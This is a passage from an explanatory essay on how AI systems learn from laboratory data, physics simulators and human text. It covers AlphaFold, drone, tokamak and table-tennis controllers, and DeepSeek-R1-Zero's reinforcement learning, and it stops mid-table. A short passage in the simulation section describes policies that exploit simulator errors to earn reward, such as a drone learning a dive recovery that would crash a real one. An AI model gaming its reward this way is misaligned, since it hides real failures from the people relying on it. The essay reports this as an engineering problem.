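Later systems relied even more on human text. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) explains that earlier systems depended on symbolic checkers both to generate training data and to guide their searches. At the 2025 IMO, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model instead wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both reached gold-medal level, with full marks on five of the six problems. Systems could therefore write correct proofs at this level without a formal checker, but people had to read the proofs to verify them. General-purpose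 models began solving well-known open problems a year later.

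## AlphaFold and learning from laboratory measurements

A computer can check a formal proof or a method for multiplying matrices by itself, but checking a predicted protein structure requires measuring the real protein in a laboratory. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaFold 2 by supervised learning on structures from the Protein Data Bank, without self-play or rewards from an environment.

People still group AlphaFold with AlphaZero because neither program learned by imitating experts, and both beat programs that relied more on formulas and procedures people had designed.

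### Measurements and expert predictions

AlphaFold was trained to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured, so it could improve its score only by getting closer to those measurements. Its potential accuracy therefore depended on the accuracy and variety of the measurements rather than on the skill of human predictors. If DeepMind had instead trained a network to reproduce leading researchers' predictions, much as it trained AlphaGo to reproduce human moves in the first stage, training would have penalized the network for being right wherever the researchers were wrong.

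Laboratory measurements also contain errors. When Jumper and colleagues calculated AlphaFold 2's typical error, they left out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, partly because some apparent prediction errors come from flaws in the crystal structures.

Measurements also take a lot of work. Carugo and Djinović-Carugo (2023), in *Structural biology*, report that the first protein structure, published in 1958, took more than 20 years to determine. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 and held 684 entries by 1991 and more than 206,000 by 2023. AlphaFold 2 depended on this archive, which laboratories had spent half a century filling, whereas AlphaZero generated its own chess games in hours.

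### What related proteins reveal

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Researchers had tried for more than 50 years to predict this shape from the order of the amino acids.

Some of them used physics. They wrote an energy function, a formula that scores how stable a shape is, and searched for the shape with the lowest energy. Others looked for clues in evolution. Different species often have related versions of the same protein, and a multiple sequence alignment lists these versions in rows, with matching positions in the same column. Here are two columns from an imaginary alignment:

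| Species | Charge at position 12 | Charge at position 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Negative |
| B | Positive | Negative |
| C | Negative | Positive |
| D | Negative | Positive |

Opposite charges attract, so if positions 12 and 80 carry opposite charges and touch in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge may do harm unless another mutation reverses the other. Columns that change together therefore suggest that two positions are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

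AlphaFold 2 takes an alignment of related sequences as input, so it depends on measured sequences as well as measured structures. One of the databases it searches for these covers about 2.2 billion sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that removing either this database or another large one lowered the average score by less than one point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins were barely affected, while a few lost more than 20 points.

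### From an alignment to a structure

AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction in these steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and for measured structures of similar proteins, known as templates.
2. It builds two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and describes how they relate in space.
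3. A stack of 48 network blocks, the Evoformer, updates both tables. Patterns in the alignment change the pair table, and the pair table influences how the network reads the alignment.
4. A structure module treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place.
5. The network feeds the result back through the Evoformer and structure module three more times.
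6. It outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen, with a confidence score for each amino acid.

To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules that show the network's best structure after each Evoformer block. For some proteins the network found the right shape within a few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts almost until the end.

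The main training loss compares the predicted structure with the measured one from many viewpoints. In simplified form, it is the average over all i and j of:

min(‖x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ‖, 10 Å)

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted position of atom j as seen from amino acid i, and xᵢⱼ is its measured position from the same viewpoint. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre. The cap, which applies in most training steps, stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the loss. A mirror image of the correct structure has a high loss, because atoms that should be on an amino acid's left appear on its right.

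The network also learns to predict amino acids that have been hidden in the alignments. This teaches it how sequences vary without requiring any measured structures.

### Human knowledge in the network

People built a good deal of geometry and chemistry into this design:

- If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair of positions using its links to a third.
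- The structure module knows the rigid shape of an amino acid's backbone, and turning the whole protein round does not change its reasoning.
- Late in training, an extra penalty discourages overlapping atoms and impossible bonds.
- After the prediction, a conventional energy function removes any remaining violations, though this does not make the structure more accurate.

The designers left out other knowledge. For example, they gave the network no formula for hydrogen bonds, and it learned to predict them from the measured structures.

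The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, discusses the design in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. He points out that it makes it easy for the three pairs in a triangle to exchange information but doesn't force the network to obey the rule about triangles. He contrasts AlphaFold 2 with the first AlphaFold, from 2018, which predicted a table of distances and then fitted a structure to them in a separate step. In AlphaFold 2, errors in the final structure train the whole network.

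Some of the built-in geometry mattered less than AlQuraishi expected. When Jumper and colleagues removed the part of the structure module that compares amino acids in three-dimensional space, accuracy hardly changed. It dropped considerably only when they also stopped feeding the network's output back into it.

### The blind test of 2020

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test of protein structure prediction. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that entrants typically have three weeks to return their predictions. The organizers choose targets that are harder than the average new structure, and some have no detectable relatives among the known structures.

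Jumper and colleagues compared the 146 entries on 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. With the side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, is the percentage of amino acids that lie within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, which is in the range of experimental structures. When the results came in under a group number, one assessor, Nick Grishin, said that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

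*Protein Structure Prediction* breaks the results down by difficulty, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. BAKER, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had the best overall score among the other groups it compared:

| Targets | Number | AlphaFold 2 | BAKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with templates | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Hard, with templates | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Borderline | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
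| No usable template | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All | 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

The gap was widest for proteins with no usable template, so AlphaFold 2 was doing more than copying known structures. BAKER also competed in the category where experts may use their own judgement, so the comparison is roughly equivalent to AlphaGo's matches against professionals.

However, the result does not show how a program that learns from measurements compares with programs that don't, because other leading groups also used neural networks trained on the archive. Those groups combined the networks with more hand-designed steps. CASP14 compared complete systems, so it can't separate the effects of AlphaFold 2's data, design and computing power.

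AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on proteins outside CASP. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relatives in its training data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, even though these were whole chains, which are harder to predict accurately than single domains.

### Training on its own predictions

Self-distillation let AlphaFold 2 learn from proteins outside the archive. A first network, trained on measured structures, predicted roughly 350,000 more, and these predictions supplied most of the training examples for a new network. Jumper and colleagues kept only the parts of each prediction to which the first network assigned high confidence, and they trained the new network from random parameters.

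*SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, a blog post on how structure predictors use artificial data, describes the confidence filter. For each pair of positions, the network predicts how likely different distances are. The filter compares this prediction with the usual pattern for positions equally far apart along the chain:

cᵢ = average over nearby j of KL(p_usual, pᵢⱼ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the analysis of AlphaZero's search. Suppose the usual chances of a short, medium or long distance between a pair of residues are 20%, 30% and 50%. If the network predicts the same percentages, it has learned nothing specific about this pair, and the divergence is zero. If it predicts 90%, 8% and 2%, the divergence is about 1.7. Training excluded positions where the average divergence was below 0.5.

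Jumper and colleagues made it possible for a new network to learn from its predecessor's predictions by giving it a harder task. The first network made its predictions from full alignments, while the new one had to reproduce them from only a sample of each alignment and a section of the protein.

AlphaZero's training works in a similar way. Its network learns to immediately suggest the moves that a search needed hundreds of simulations to find. In both cases, the program produces a training target that is usually better than the learner's first guess.

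Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2 has no outside check on the predicted structures it trains on. The rules determine the result of each AlphaZero game, so a network that misjudges a position is eventually corrected. If AlphaFold 2's first network is confidently wrong about some kind of protein, the second learns the mistake as if it were a measurement. The filter can't prevent this, because it measures how specific a prediction is, not whether it is true. The measured structures in the training mixture limit the damage, but only for proteins similar to those in the archive. DeepMind also retrained the network only once, whereas AlphaZero keeps generating new games as it improves.

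Jumper and colleagues measured the benefit of self-distillation by comparing networks with and without it on the CASP14 domains and on 2,261 newer chains with little similarity to known structures. They plotted the gain on a chart, but in the text they wrote only that accuracy improved "considerably". Self-distillation improved a network that was already highly accurate after training on the archive alone.

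### Retraining with fewer structures

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without its training code. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) wrote their own version, *OpenFold*, matched the original's accuracy, and then retrained it on much smaller sets of structures. They left out self-distillation when retraining because predictions from a fully trained network would have leaked information from the structures they had removed.

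The lDDT score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in a predicted structure match the real ones. With all of the roughly 132,000 unique structures, the network peaked at an lDDT of 0.83 in the early phase of training. It exceeded 0.81 with 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains and still reached 0.64 with only 1,000.

The first AlphaFold trained on more than 100,000 chains and had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13 in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design needs about a hundredth of the data. This probably overstates the reduction, because the two scores come from different proteins and CASP's targets are unusually hard. Even so, the better design clearly made up for having far fewer measured structures.

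A random sample of 1,000 chains still contains many kinds of shape, so the researchers also removed whole kinds. Proteins consist largely of helices, which are coils, and sheets, which are strands lying side by side. A standard classification divides protein domains into four classes by their mix of helices and sheets, then into 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies, which are more specific arrangements. The researchers set aside 100 topologies or five architectures for testing and trained on some or all of the rest. This table shows the scores on a common set of recent structures:

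| Share of the remaining kinds used in training | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The variety of the training chains mattered as well as their number. The network trained on about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

In the most extreme test, one network trained almost entirely on helical proteins and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on domains containing both structures. The network trained on helices gave the sheets in one protein roughly the right shape, but placed their atoms too imprecisely for standard software to recognize them as sheets. In a protein made mostly of sheets, it wrongly predicted a small helix.

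These results suggest that the network learns how short stretches of sequence relate to local shapes, and can combine those shapes into folds it has never seen. A network that had only memorized whole folds would have failed. But neither training set entirely excluded the other type of structure, since mainly helical proteins contain a few sheets and vice versa. The training runs were also short, and networks at that stage haven't learned the rarer local structures.

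A bigger qualification is that Ahdritz and colleagues did not reduce the alignments. Alignments carry so much information about shape that early methods could predict some structures from them without training on any measured ones. The experiments therefore show that a network needs few measured structures when it has billions of measured sequences. It is unknown whether the design would do as well on a problem with no evolutionary record.

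### Where the predictions are weak

AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, although having more than 100 adds little. It also does badly on parts of a protein that get their shape from contact with other proteins.

Carugo and Djinović-Carugo list further problems. AlphaFold 2 does not seem suitable for predicting how a mutation changes a protein's structure. It also predicts a single fixed shape, although many proteins change shape as they work, and over 30% of the protein content of animals, plants and other complex organisms has no fixed shape. Even its good predictions differ more from crystal structures than two crystal structures of the same protein differ from each other.

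The training data explains much of this. Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold 2 learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and the archive mostly records proteins held still in one state.

### AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 has less built-in geometry than AlphaFold 2. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which learns to recover a structure from atom positions with random noise added. To make a prediction, the model starts with random atom positions and refines them step by step.

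AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which tends to produce something plausible even when there is no right answer, and it predicted compact structures for regions that have no fixed shape. The team reduced this problem by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts long, loose loops for such regions, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. Laboratory structures usually omit these regions, so AlphaFold 3 could not easily have learned this from them.

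*SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* reports that AlphaFold 3 also trained on about 41 million predicted structures of single proteins and drew roughly half its examples from the archive. But it learned to estimate its own errors from measured structures only. A predicted structure may be wrong, so comparing a new prediction with it doesn't show how accurate the new one is.

On 428 complexes of a protein with a small molecule, AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than Vina, a conventional program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though Vina was given information from the solved protein structure. This was a more direct win over human-designed methods than AlphaFold 2's win at CASP14.

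The results for RNA were less impressive. On ten RNA targets from the 2022 CASP, Abramson and colleagues' model beat the automated methods they compared it with, but not the best group that used human experts. Ten targets are too few for a firm conclusion. Scarce data may partly explain the weaker results, as Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the archive.

AlphaFold 3 still has trouble predicting how proteins change shape. One group of proteins has an open shape when alone and a closed shape when bound to a small molecule, but the program predicted the closed shape in both cases. For antibodies attached to their targets, accuracy kept improving as the team ran the program more times, up to 1,000, and picked the prediction with the highest confidence.

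### Predicted structures in newer models

Models released in 2025 rely even more heavily on predicted structures. SeedFold trained on 26.5 million predicted structures and 180,000 measured ones, with equal weight on each group. When its developers removed the predictions partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell immediately. They suggest that diffusion models need far more examples than laboratories can provide because they have so little built-in geometry. An earlier open model, Boltz-1, trained only on measured structures in its final stage, so not every model of this kind needs predictions until the end of training.

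OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, goes furthest in training on predicted structures, which make up 97% of its training data according to the post. That figure matches the number of structures in each collection, so it may not reflect how often the predicted ones were used in training.

The newer models still depend on laboratory measurements, because the predictions they trained on came from AlphaFold 2 or AlphaFold 3, which had learned from the archive. SeedFold has also, in effect, learned AlphaFold 2's geometric design from millions of examples. The public AlphaFold database, which holds hundreds of millions of predictions, depends on laboratory measurements too. In *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) credit the Protein Data Bank and the sequence archives as the database's foundations. They also had to update the database because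 it had fallen several years behind newly measured sequences.

Adding more predictions is unlikely to fix errors that the older models share. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* (2026) still lists invented structures, regions without a fixed shape and proteins with several shapes among AlphaFold 3's weaknesses. For proteins that move, most of the missing information is not in the archive either, so researchers would have to measure it or find a sufficiently accurate way to simulate it.

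## Controllers trained in simulation and used on real machines

AlphaFold needed laboratory measurements because nobody could simulate protein folding accurately with a practical amount of computation. Engineers know the main equations for a drone or a fusion device, so they can train a controller in a simulator by reinforcement learning before running it on the real machine. Unlike a Go program's simulator, which is exact, this simulator only approximates the machine.

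### The gap between simulation and reality

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two kinds of gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy π does in each of them:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. No simulator is perfect, so engineers can't remove the reality gap, but a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can still have a small performance gap.

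Simulators are inaccurate for many reasons. Most treat a robot's parts as rigid, although real parts bend and vibrate. They simplify contact and friction to save computation, so a hand that grips well in simulation may drop a real object. They also rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load. If a simulated drone always has full thrust available, it may learn to pull out of a dive at the last moment, and a real drone with a weak battery would then hit the ground.

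Reinforcement learning makes errors in a simulator more dangerous, because it rewards any behaviour that works there, including behaviour that works only because of those errors.

Engineers can correct the simulator with measurements from the real machine. They can also use domain randomization, which varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy has to work with all of them.

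### How Swift learned to race

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flies itself using only its onboard sensors and computer.

Swift's vision system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation. A small neural network, the policy, receives this estimate along with the position of the next gate and its own previous command. It sets the total thrust and the rate of rotation, the same controls human pilots use.

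The policy did not learn from recordings of human flights. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 100 drones at once, each starting at a random gate, for a total of 100 million steps. This took 50 minutes on one workstation. At every step, the reward was:

r = r_progress + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

- r_progress = λ(d_before − d_after), where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate and λ is a constant
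- r_view is higher when the camera points towards the next gate
- r_smooth favours gentle changes in the commands
- r_crash is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, and 0 otherwise

Between two gates, the progress rewards add up to a constant λ times the reduction in distance to the next gate, so a detour earns nothing extra. Each simulated flight lasts at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone passes more gates and earns more reward. An untrained drone would almost never finish a lap, so it would have learned very little from a reward given only for finishing. The designers also rewarded keeping the next gate in view because they knew that seeing it makes the position estimate more accurate.

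### Fifty seconds of real flight

To correct the simulator, the team flew a simulation-trained policy around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. External cameras recorded the drone's true position. The team then improved the simulator in three steps:

1. They compared Swift's own position estimates with the true positions and fitted a statistical model that generates similar errors at random.
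2. They compared the real accelerations with the simulated ones. For any situation, the corrected simulator finds the five most similar recorded moments and adds their average difference.
3. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps with both corrections.

A second round of corrections brought almost no further improvement. Besides the 50 seconds of real data, the team had already used flights on the same track to fit the simulator's aerodynamic model, and flight logs to fit its battery model. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to the week of practice the human pilots had on the track.

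The team also tested three alternatives in simulation: a policy trained in an idealized simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the track under ideal conditions, where the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or position errors, none of them finished a lap, while Swift's policy finished in every condition.

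This comparison favoured Swift because the test drew its position errors from the same model used to train Swift. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was not entirely fair, so they also gave the alternatives the error model. The alternatives improved, but only Swift's policy finished reliably.

### Races against three champions

Swift then raced three champions on a track with seven gates and 75-metre laps. The first drone to complete three laps won.

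| Opponent | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | Drone Racing League world champion, 2019 | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | MultiGP International Open World Cup champion, twice | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Swiss champion, three times | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If it and the champions were equally good, it would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the score supports the claim that Swift raced at champion level but not that it was better than the champions. It was probably faster over a clean run, because its best race time was half a second shorter than any human's.

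Swift lost ten races, four because it hit the opponent's drone, four because it hit a gate, and two because it was slower. The policy received no information about its opponent, so it could not avoid a collision or slow down to protect a lead. It had also never been trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on if their drone can still fly. A change in lighting could make its vision system fail.

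Swift had advantages over the human pilots in reaction time and sensing. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had motion sensors, while the pilots sat on the ground and could not feel their drones accelerate. However, the pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 images per second compared with Swift's 30.

Faster reactions helped Swift take off 0.12 seconds earlier on average, but that explains only part of its half-second lead. It also made tighter turns. In one manoeuvre, a half-loop down through two gates, the humans were faster at the start and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to optimize over a longer stretch of track, since human pilots plan only about one gate ahead.

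### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion research device that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Engineers usually design several controllers that work together, and changing the plasma's shape takes a lot of new work. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network for the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network adjusts the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

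The control network learned in a simulator that calculates the balance between magnetic forces and the plasma's pressure. The simulator was slow, so the team ran 5,000 copies at once, usually for one to three days. They then used the network on the real device without further training.

The simulator's designers could not know the exact pressure and electrical resistance of a future plasma, so they varied both between training runs, within ranges taken from earlier experiments, and did not give the network the values. They also added the delays and noise they had measured in the real equipment. They penalized the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so it had little chance to learn a strategy that relied on the simulator's known errors.

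In a basic test on the real tokamak, the plasma's boundary was typically within 0.75 cm of its target, inside the team's goal of 2 cm. The network also produced several plasma shapes that interest fusion researchers, including one proposed for ITER, a much larger tokamak. In another experiment, it held two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds.

Degrave and colleagues considered learning from records of past experiments but doubted that the records were varied enough. For a new shape such as the droplets, there might be no examples. They say that existing methods could probably have stabilized the droplets too, with much more design work. The team did not directly compare the network with conventional controllers, so the main advantage they demonstrated is flexibility. A conventional controller still had to create each plasma before the network took over.

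### MonoRace and domain randomization

The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces domain randomization for images to 2017, when a program trained only on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. OpenAI later varied both the simulated physics and the images to train a robot hand, widening the range of variation as the hand improved, until it could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

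*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from Delft University of Technology that succeeded Swift as the leading racing drone. Unlike Swift's policy, it relied heavily on randomized dynamics in training. It won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organizers built the drones, chose the track and banned external position tracking, making this a more independent test than Swift's. MonoRace had only one camera and its motion sensors.

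The drone's policy trained in a simplified simulator that varied most physical properties by about 40% or 50%. More variation seemed to make the drone safer but slower. The policies trained mostly with 50% variation took 19 to 24 seconds to complete two laps, while the others took 16 to 19. The team also changed the rewards and other settings, so variation may not explain the whole difference.

In the knockout event, MonoRace beat three human world champions, one in each round. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while the fastest human time in the event was 19.14. None of its opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and MonoRace did not record one in the final either. Three races are too few to show how reliably it would win, but its times leave little doubt that it was faster.

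Randomization worked for MonoRace, though it had failed in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests. The results are compatible because the systems differed in vision, controls and ranges of variation. Real data also helped MonoRace. The team used flight images to correct the camera's angle after crashes and repairs, and trained the gate detector on both artificial and real images.

The simulator predicted MonoRace's real lap times well but its crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model errors in the vision system. The policy that won the competition's time trial completed five of seven real flights. Both crashes happened when the drone's acceleration sensor reached its limit. The team then programmed the drone to calculate its acceleration from its physics model when this happened, and it completed the remaining three flights. Like Swift, MonoRace could not detect other drones, and in a race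 between four autonomous drones it flew into one it was about to lap.

### Ace and professional table tennis

A table tennis robot has to respond to a person who is actively trying to beat it. Sony AI's robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players in its earlier tests but lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026:

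| Player | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% on one day, 100% on another | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Ace therefore played at a professional level but was not clearly better than the best human players. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with more power or better serves could break through its defence.

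The players were also facing Ace for the first time, so a professional who could practise against it might do much better.

Ace learned to rally by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the simulated rallies began from moments in recorded human games, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. The recordings provided examples of the kinds of ball Ace would face, and it learned to return them by trial and error. To prepare Ace for professionals, the team added shots from matches against stronger players, because a simulator of ball flight can't predict how a professional will choose to hit the ball.

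The team also used match data to improve the simulator's models of the ball's flight and its bounce on the table and racket. Ace improved partly because Sony AI gave it lighter parts, stronger motors, faster ball detection and a larger neural network. Its 12 high-speed sensors also gave it a very different view of the ball from its opponents'.

### The physics inside the simulator

None of these four controllers learned by copying how a person flew a drone, ran a tokamak or returned a ball. All of them depended on scientific knowledge that people had written into a simulator and on measurements of real machines:

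| System | Physics in the simulator | Real measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | Motion, propeller lift, drag and battery voltage | Flight data for the simulator and its corrections |
| Tokamak controller | Magnetic forces, plasma pressure and electrical circuits | Ranges for plasma properties; equipment noise and delays |
| MonoRace | Motors and aerodynamic forces | Camera images and flight data for the vision system |
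| Ace | Ball flight and bounces | Human shots; corrections to the physics models |

The physics equations in a simulator are a larger human contribution than the rules of Go. People invented the rules of Go, but they had to discover the equations for drag or plasma, which describe the world only approximately. These equations still don't specify how to race well. For example, Swift's simulator contained a formula for propeller lift, but Swift had to learn where to turn.

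The approach is harder to apply where the physics is difficult to calculate, as it often is when robots handle objects. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a pretrained model that learned robot tasks by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation, without demonstrations of those tasks. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with none before this training, but it was still far less reliable than a skilled person.

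A learned simulator may help with such tasks. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compares reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator with reinforcement learning in a world model, a neural network that, like MuZero's, predicts the results of actions. Policies trained in the world model did better on a real robot in three of four tasks. A world model for robots requires less hand-written physics than a conventional simulator but more recorded data from the physical world.

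## Reinforcement learning on language models

A drone controller such as Swift starts with random parameters and learns to fly from simulated experience. A language model starts reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict human text, including worked solutions in mathematics and programming, so it can solve some hard problems before it receives its first reward.

This head start makes trial and error practical, but it also makes it hard to tell new skills from ones the model had already learned from people.

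### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions, because human patterns of reasoning might limit what it explored (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, September 2025).

Training repeats these steps:

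1. The program picks a question whose answer it can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with test cases.
2. The model writes 16 separate answers. Each contains some reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. A rule gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model also earns a reward for using the right format, but the reasoning itself gets no score.
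4. Training makes the answers that did better than the rest of their group more probable, and the others less probable.

The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It turns the reward rᵢ of each answer into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If only correctness counts, the advantages in a group of 16 are:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
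|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success therefore has a strong effect, while a question that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing.

The update resembles the original AlphaGo's reinforcement rule, with Aᵢ in place of the result of the game. It also shares that rule's weakness of giving every step of a successful answer the same credit, including any mistaken ones. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the model and adds a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy. The team replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 training steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

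DeepSeek-R1-Zero has neither the tree search nor the value estimate that made AlphaZero's training targets informative. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team tried a tree search over the steps of an answer. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when the team capped the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers, partly because a model that checks its work may later reverse what it has written. AlphaProof's tree search had the advantage that Lean could check each step.

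The full run took 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. It used 512 GPUs for roughly 198 hours. The team put the cost at $202,000, not counting the far more expensive training of the base model. They left mathematical proofs out of the questions because they had no reliable way to check them.

### What changed during training

During training, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors.

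The answers also became much longer, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. The model learned by itself to use the extra space, but people decided when to provide it, so Guo and colleagues are not quite right to attribute the growth in reasoning only to the model's own adaptation.

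Another possible explanation for the model's progress is that the base model had read answers from OpenAI's models on the web and learned to reproduce their style of reasoning. To test this, the team applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Long chains of reasoning from other AI systems are therefore not necessary for improvement, although the model had read a lot of mathematics written by people.

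RL did not work on every base model. In early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, also improved, so a model's prior training probably matters as well as its size.

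### Why R1 brought human examples back

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. A correct result received the same reward however the model reached it, so training did not discourage either problem. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training did not include.

DeepSeek made a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to fix these problems. The team first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied RL with an extra reward for staying in one language. They then trained the base model again on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. A final round of RL added rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

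Models wrote most of the reasoning in these examples. For the first stage, DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated solutions and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. People therefore contributed more to the style than to the mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* gives improving the product as the main motive, and says the raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

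The table shows scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer:

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
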